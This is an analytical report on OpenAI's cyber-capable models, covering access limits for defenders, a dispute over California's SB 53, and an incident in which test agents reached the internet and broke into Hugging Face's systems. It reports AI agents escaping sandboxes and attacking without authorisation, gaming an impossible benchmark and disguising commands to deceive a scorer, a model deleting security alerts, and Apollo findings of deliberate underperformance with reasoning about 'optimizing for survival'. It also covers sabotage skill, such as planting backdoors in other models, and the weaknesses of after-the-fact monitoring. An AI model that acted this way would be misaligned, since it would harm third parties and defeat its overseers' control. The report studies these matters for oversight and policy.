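Restrictions also hinder defenders, many of whom have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A large security vendor can assign someone to handle applications and account controls, but a small water utility may have nobody to do it. In April, OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it now also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity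 ecosystem, which seems likely to favour the vendor.

OpenAI responded on 3 September with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help that it hoped defenders would use within six months. OpenAI is giving priority to groups such as water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The commitment is a hundred times the size of February's, but much of it consists of OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company far less than their stated value. For a utility without security staff, the training may be more useful than the subsidised access.

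OpenAI said at the time that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. It did not say how many were in each tier, how many applicants it had turned down or how many members had lost access. The total is small compared with the need, since the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, OpenAI's partner in a pilot for public bodies and water systems, serves thousands of organisations in the United States alone.

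Enrolling more members would give the identity checks more chances to fail, and OpenAI admits they will not always work. If one in every thousand members were malicious, a programme of 5,000 would give about five malicious people access. Security keys make it harder to steal a member's account, but they don't stop a member from misusing it. Verification gives OpenAI a name to investigate, which should deter criminals the police can reach more than state agencies that can supply false papers.

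Competing models may matter more than any of these weaknesses. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, so its similar score did not by itself mean that attackers had an alternative. An open-weight model of similar ability would give them one, because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

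OpenAI had already predicted in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Until then, restricting a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber can give defenders more time to fix vulnerabilities, and the case for doing so is strongest for tools that write working exploits. Once attackers have an equivalent model, refusing requests from honest defenders still hinders their work about as much as before but provides much less protection.

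## The claim that the release broke California law

OpenAI designed the monitor, the account penalties and the trusted-access programme to stop people from misusing GPT-5.3-Codex. Its Preparedness Framework also provides for misalignment safeguards, which protect against harm that a model causes on its own. Within a week of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had left these safeguards out and had probably broken a new California law by doing so. OpenAI denied it.

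### What SB 53 requires

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, and it has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

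Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The law lets the company decide almost all of the framework's substance. The company may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

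SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so as the text is written, a company that breaks its framework because of an honest misreading has still broken the law.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault,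 extortion or theft if a person did it.

The law's thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, which concerns thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For cyberattacks, though, the law is narrower in one respect. It covers a model that breaks into systems unsupervised, but seems to exclude one that a gang directs step by step, because people are supervising it. The misalignment safeguards in dispute are therefore closer to the law's concerns than most of the misuse safeguards OpenAI had spent months building.

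A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, including whether each day of non-compliance is a separate one. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exemption for good-faith statements.

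The same amendments removed assessments of internal-use risk from the public disclosure rules. Companies instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. California officials may therefore know more than the public about how OpenAI assessed its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The Midas Project's allegation

On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that the release broke California law in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, and that SB 53 had made the framework binding.

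The group later restated its case in Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its system card that it was activating the safeguards associated with High. Gallagher points out that, much later in the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This contrast could support a charge that OpenAI misled the public, but the charge is weak because OpenAI disclosed the gap itself. The charge that it broke the framework is more serious.

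That charge depends on two assumptions. The first is that the Preparedness Framework was the document that California law bound OpenAI to follow in February. In May, OpenAI named a different document as its framework under the law. But in the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant and did not deny that the law bound it to follow that document.

The other assumption is that GPT-5.3-Codex is large enough to count as a frontier model. OpenAI did not disclose in the system card how much computing power it used to train the model. The law counts both the computing power used to train an earlier model and the power used to modify it, so an updated model is more likely to qualify. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, which suggests that it did not think the model was exempt.

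The disputed requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, so any breach would have begun when staff started using the model widely, before the public release. The framework does not define "large-scale", but internal use seems to have been extensive. In launch material quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment.

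### The disputed wording

In the framework's table of thresholds, the required safeguards column for High cybersecurity capability lists safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. In the next column, which describes the risk, OpenAI writes that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to control every other risk.

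A separate table has an entry for long-range autonomy, the ability to act at length without human direction. The potential response listed there is that OpenAI will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category.

In a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every internal deployment with High cyber capability. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

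The two interpretations fit the framework's text differently:

| Passage | If High cyber capability is enough | If long-range autonomy is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Fits as written | Needs a condition that the column does not contain |
| Description of the risk | Gives the reason for having safeguards before a model becomes autonomous | Fits as written |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | Extends the duty to biology and AI self-improvement | Makes the requirement in the cybersecurity row nearly redundant |

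OpenAI's best argument comes from the heading of the first column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column, and the misalignment risk arises only in an autonomous model, then a model without autonomy does not need the safeguard for that risk.

But the list of safeguards favours the critics. OpenAI limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. It could have made autonomy a condition in the same list, but it did not.

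The entry on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret, but it probably means that a model needs a misalignment report if it has both long-range autonomy and a High rating. The entries in this table describe responses to a capability once someone has found it, and one of them refers to "the discovered capability". OpenAI probably did not intend the literal reading, which would require the report for any model with High capability in any category, including every model that OpenAI has treated as High in biology since July 2025.

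This does little to help OpenAI. If every autonomous model with a High rating already needs a misalignment report, OpenAI had little reason to list misalignment safeguards again for cybersecurity alone, unless it wanted a stricter rule there.

An appendix gives the critics their best evidence. In it, OpenAI lists five claims that can show, alone or together, that a model is safe enough from misalignment:

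- The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It understands and follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee it well enough to stop harmful actions.
- The system around it denies it the access it would need to do harm.

OpenAI proposes to support the claim about autonomy with tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. The claim makes sense only if the requirement for misalignment safeguards also covers models without that ability, and OpenAI has to show that they lack it. Otherwise, OpenAI could never use the claim, because every model subject to the requirement would have long-range autonomy. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so the passage is not conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's interpretation.

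An independent reading from before the dispute partly supports OpenAI. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards. He added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear". He was not trying to excuse OpenAI, which he called very untrustworthy on safety in the same article. His uncertainty is good evidence that the framework was ambiguous and that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity in February.

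Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, disagreed. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan", and that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. thezvi also found the passage unambiguous and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had investigated and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

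Calvin and thezvi go too far in denying any ambiguity, but their interpretation is better than OpenAI's. Under their interpretation every passage serves a purpose, while OpenAI's makes one requirement nearly redundant and one of the five claims useless.

Nolan also quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who called the apparent breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. He argued that a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, so long as it does not break the plan or lie about it. His group also said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. This criticism is fair, because the duty to follow a framework would mean little if a company could settle every ambiguity in its own favour after the fact. OpenAI could have amended the framework and published its reasons. Instead, it explained its intended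 meaning on the day of the release and left the amendment for a future version.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy

Autonomy matters under both interpretations, so the choice between them is less important than it first appears. They differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the company needed no misalignment safeguards unless the model had that ability.

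OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. Its example was Terminal-Bench, the command-line test on which GPT-5.3-Codex had clearly beaten its predecessor. OpenAI did not say what score would have indicated long-range autonomy, so the result cannot show that the model lacked it.

Other results in the system card suggest considerable autonomy. CAISI, the US government's testing body, saw the model make progress through tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency" on Cyber Range.

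In the Cyber Range's EDR Evasion scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off enough alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI closed this route, the model tried similar methods without success and also tried to take the logging program apart. The model was not disobeying, since the scenario called for evading defences, but a model would need the same skill to escape OpenAI's oversight.

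Some evidence also supports OpenAI's view. The model had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an operation requires it, and Cyber Range did not test for such deception.

The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But a model can lead a ranking and still fall well short of a dangerous level. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, had estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, this was well below what a model would need to conduct AI research alone or to copy itself and spread beyond human control.

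The same article reports a figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Models were improving so quickly that a reassuring result from November was weak evidence about a model released in February. Lyptus Research later measured GPT-5.3-Codex's own figure on hacking tasks at 10.5 hours with a large budget.

OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy is also hard to reconcile with its High rating. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly because it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations end to end. The framework's example of long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human direction. A model that can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets has most of that ability, and perhaps all of it. Since OpenAI could not rule out such automation, it had no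 good basis for ruling out long-range autonomy.

thezvi made a similar argument from precaution. If OpenAI cannot rule out High capability in autonomy, it must treat the model as High there too. Strictly, the framework has no High level for autonomy, because that is a research category without thresholds, so OpenAI was not breaking an explicit rule. But the argument from consistency is strong. In cybersecurity, OpenAI resolved its doubt by adding safeguards, whereas in autonomy it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require them.

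### Monitoring and sabotage

OpenAI had some protection against misalignment. About five months before the release, it had begun monitoring its internally deployed models, and the system had grown to cover all internal use of Codex with standard supporting software. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed a model's actions afterward. OpenAI conceded that the monitoring could not prevent harm, or stop a model from undermining other safeguards, well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

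If the requirement applied, this admission in the system card means OpenAI could not have met it through oversight. It would have had to rely on another of the five claims, most plausibly that the model lacked autonomy or was well enough aligned.

OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was aligned. It said its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, examined a nearly final version of the model and found low but nonzero rates of covert deception, similar to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

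Apollo's results on ability were more worrying. Its sabotage tests require a model to compromise another model by retraining it, for example by planting a hidden backdoor or teaching it to underperform on purpose. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and substantially outperformed human machine-learning practitioners.

Each sabotage score is an average of the model's best result in ten attempts, so it measures what the model can do at its best and is a poor measure of its reliability. The tasks were short, ran in a sandbox, and did not test whether the model could hide its work from realistic monitoring. Apollo also explicitly told the model to commit the sabotage. The scores therefore show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the technical skill to sabotage AI research, but not that it would do so without being told to or that it would avoid detection.

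Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no goal that would explain this. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A model that hides its abilities could make the results of any autonomy test look more reassuring than they should. Apollo did not report this behaviour on tests like Terminal-Bench, so the finding is only a reason for caution about the proxies.

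Apollo noted that the improvement in sabotage skill might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's defence was largely an argument of this kind. Its public reply to the Midas Project relied on evidence that the model was unable to act alone, although OpenAI had better evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

On the published evidence, OpenAI probably did not follow its framework as written. A court might still accept the company's interpretation of the framework, especially because the Safety Advisory Group had considered the question of autonomy. Good faith could also reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The system card contains no evidence that the missing safeguards led to any harm.

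### The attorney general and the size of the fine

A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI arose from a different event, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Nolan reported that fines could run into millions of dollars, though that would require several violations. Gallagher doubted that the maximum of $1 million per violation would deter a company valued at $730 billion. thezvi wrote that he would not delay the model by even a day to avoid such a fine, and thought the law was mainly useful for making it easy to tell people that OpenAI appeared to have broken it. He also worried that SB 53 punishes a company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them, since a competitor with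 a vaguer framework would have had no specific commitment to break.

Johnston renewed his complaint after the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The incident is little evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because it involved newer and stronger models. But OpenAI can no longer use its earlier defence for those newer models, since even on its own interpretation, High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy requires misalignment safeguards.

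### A separate framework for the law

By then, the law applied to a different OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 and named as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. This may explain why Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July, after writing in February that the law had made OpenAI's safety commitments binding.

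The new document repeats the definition of High in cybersecurity almost word for word, as "Tier 2", but omits the requirement at the centre of the February dispute. Under the new document, reaching that tier does not automatically require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI promises more generally to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and says that its process covers, "in some cases", the risk that internally deployed models get round oversight.

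The document treats loss of control as a separate category with its own tiers, which OpenAI describes as mostly exploratory. A model reaches the middle tier if it roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its reasoning. A model could therefore have High cyber skills without reaching that tier, and the framework would not specify any misalignment safeguards for it.

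The change cannot excuse a breach in February, but it makes a similar claim about a later model much harder to bring under SB 53. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why it had left the requirement out. It may have wanted a document that also suited European law, for which the Frontier Governance Framework serves as a public summary. The more specific commitment is now in the document that is no longer enforceable under SB 53, as thezvi's argument would predict.

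According to Gallagher, Anthropic had already made a similar division by publishing a separate, much thinner framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and keeping its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the standards they are judged by, and points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator. The article also gives the opposing view of Dean Ball, who considers the law's lack of detailed rules a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

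### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing to detect serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

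OpenAI said that its new protections had taken substantial engineering work and had delayed its research at great cost. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for them, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI had warned Governor Gavin Newsom about the burden on small companies. The present law limits this problem because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the problem would grow if California extended the new rules to smaller firms.

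The proposal would make part of what the Midas Project asked for in February a legal requirement, which a company could not remove by rewriting its framework. If the law required monitoring but did not require developers to be able to stop a model in time, it might still allow the after-the-fact review that OpenAI had called inadequate for a Safeguards Report. As reported, the proposal would also let companies interpret their own frameworks when they release a model, and the attorney general could challenge them only afterwards.

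## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI called for a stricter law, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to share. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and a research model that OpenAI never released.

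The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI intended each agent to work in a sandbox without access to the internet or the other agents.

### From the first notes to the break-in

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through this service. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet use.

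A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

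| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shares them with the others |
| 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 | The intrusion ends |
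| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent system has attacked it |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | OpenAI connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI makes the connection public |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control in several. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

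OpenAI took eight days to notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about a separate set of agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The research model did most of the damage. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. One Sol agent ran code on another Hugging Face server, using an attack method that the research model's agents had already used, but failed to get further. Two other Sol agents read small amounts of private data.

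### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, though many may not have found the board.

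The trouble began with 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. In at least some of them, the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit cannot be exploited. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings that count as correct answers. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully at that point. Instead they spent days trying to get around the check they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

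Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to the tasks. Both accounts describe reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. But Wijk and colleagues' account better explains why the agents carried on after they could already produce the answers.

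There is no sign that the models wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. Fortune also reported that the AI did not know it was hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

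The agents also tried to deceive the scorer about what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, mostly studied the week of the attack, and relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their finding about the size of the attack is probably the firmest, because they had the messages themselves. Their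 finding about the motive depends more on how they and their AI assistants interpreted the attacking agents' written reasoning.

### Safeguards for customers, and a test without them

Most of the safeguards OpenAI had built for the High rating since February, including the monitor, the account penalties and trusted access, dealt with customers. In July, OpenAI itself had given the agents a legitimate task, so there was no malicious customer to stop. It had also deliberately switched off its production classifiers, the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work.

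OpenAI had a good reason to test without the filters, because a test with them on would measure the filters as well as the model. But this means that to decide whether a model is High or Critical, OpenAI has to run it in its least protected form before anyone knows how capable it is.

OpenAI says that its production filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. They would presumably have flagged the assigned work too, because the test required the agents to write exploits, and blocking that would have ended the test. Containing the agents during the test therefore depended on a secure sandbox, monitoring of what the agents did, and staff who were ready to stop a run. All three failed in some way between May and July.

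The framework calls for safeguards inside the company, but its security controls are mainly meant to keep intruders out. OpenAI had also argued in February that the framework's misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What the system card had said about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, the day after the agents got back onto the internet. The card treated Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. It described the launch safeguards as OpenAI's "most robust yet".

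According to a summary by Tabbit, the card said that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but had not completed autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. If that is right, OpenAI had evidence that Sol did not meet one of the two alternative criteria for High, or the stricter version of that criterion for Critical.

The break-in is consistent with this, because the research model led it and the Sol agent that tried to go further was stopped. But it also shows that the question leaves out what agents can do with each other's help. A Sol agent that could not have broken into Hugging Face alone could still do so with a method another agent had worked out, and testing one agent at a time would not measure that. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no member could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their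 own tasks to gather information for the rest.

The only unwanted behavior Tabbit mentions is making conflicting edits during complex tasks, a mild problem that the more capable models were generally better at avoiding than Terra and Luna. But in a test that OpenAI built after the incident, Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs on the hardest ExploitGym tasks.

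OpenAI did not raise Sol's rating. When it released an updated version in August, OpenAI again treated it as High.

### Whether the models had reached Critical

On 25 July, three people outside OpenAI told Nolan that the models might already have reached Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the research model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

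Meeting either of the framework's two conditions would have been enough for a Critical rating. The first requires working exploits for zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems.

The agents certainly found zero-days and used them without human help. Several were in the package service, and the agents also exploited other weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Whether they met the rest of the condition is more doubtful. Johnston himself pointed out that "all severity levels" is unclear, and that OpenAI might want to see a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. The agents did use such a flaw on OpenAI's machines on 19 July, but it was already public, and they adapted someone else's exploit.

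The word "many" may be a bigger obstacle than severity, though. Some of the new flaws let the agents run their own commands on a server or become its administrator, and security specialists usually rank such flaws as very serious. But a package service and one company's data-processing system are not many systems, and it is debatable whether either is critical in the way a power grid or a hospital network is. OpenAI also seems to set a high bar for a Critical rating. In August it placed GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical even though that model had found unknown flaws in Chrome and hundreds more in an operating system's kernel.

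The other condition is that a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The critics have a much better case on this condition, because the agents planned the whole operation and carried it out themselves. Their instructions did not include attacking Hugging Face, so they worked out on their own that it was worth attacking.

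OpenAI wrote in August that the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents got in partly with credentials that users had carelessly exposed, which suggests that Hugging Face was a softer target than OpenAI's description implies. But because OpenAI called the target hardened, it can hardly argue that the target was too easy for the break-in to count.

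The strongest remaining objection is that the attack may not have been novel. Using stolen credentials and gradually gaining higher levels of access are common in intrusions, and OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Yet it also calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorization. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work further. The strategy was new if that term includes how an attack is organised, but probably not if it means only the techniques.

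The framework rates a model, but the fact that hundreds of agents worked together is a weak reason to discount the break-in. OpenAI is supposed to measure what a model can do with the best support available, and any well-funded attacker could support a model with copies of itself.

The research model plausibly met the condition on novel strategies, but the published evidence doesn't show that it met the one on zero-days. The case that Sol met either condition is weak, because its agents mostly followed the research model's agents. In February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. By the same principle, it should have treated the research model as Critical until someone could show otherwise.

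OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On the day the article appeared, the company stopped all training and use of the research model. A Critical rating would have required something close to this, but the stop came after the attack. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and said that Astra had not been involved in the break-in. This implies that OpenAI had never given the research model that rating. It has not explained which part of the definition the research model failed to meet.

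### February's argument about autonomy

The break-in also weakens OpenAI's February defence that long-range autonomy was absent. Agents that pursue a goal for days, divide up the work and try to deceive whoever grades them have most of what OpenAI means by that term. These models came after GPT-5.3-Codex, but the break-in shows how little time a company gains by waiting for proof. In February OpenAI also cited its monitoring of internal Codex use, but it now says such monitoring had concentrated on coding work rather than on research tests, where the break-in began.

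### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general published a letter to Altman dated 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused OpenAI of running a dangerous test without checking that its sandbox was secure, missing earlier warnings, and not knowing about the attack until Hugging Face had found it and reported it to the FBI. They also wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy.

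They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of evidence and demanded that it protect any whistleblowers. They also told it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. That last demand is understandable, but OpenAI needs such tests to find out whether a model is High or Critical, and it would have to guess if the pause lasted long.

The letter relied on press reports, and some of it is now out of date. It says that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, but the METR investigation later found that this was not their main purpose. The charge about warnings has more support. Three weeks after the letter, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's own technical report. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, followed the letter with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney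 General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August.

### California's lawsuit

California had not signed the letter. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

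In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

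OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own chronology helps the state. By 7 July it knew that agents had taken over the package service, and it restarted the tests anyway. The decision was not obviously reckless, because OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about. But its agents had just found one unknown flaw, so it had reason to expect them to find another. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

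The complaint also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reports. If the figures count the same kind of event, this may be the most damaging allegation, because it doesn't depend on what anyone could have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

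Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, the AI safety law at issue in February. An SB 53 claim might have been harder to make after May, when OpenAI named a less specific framework under that law.

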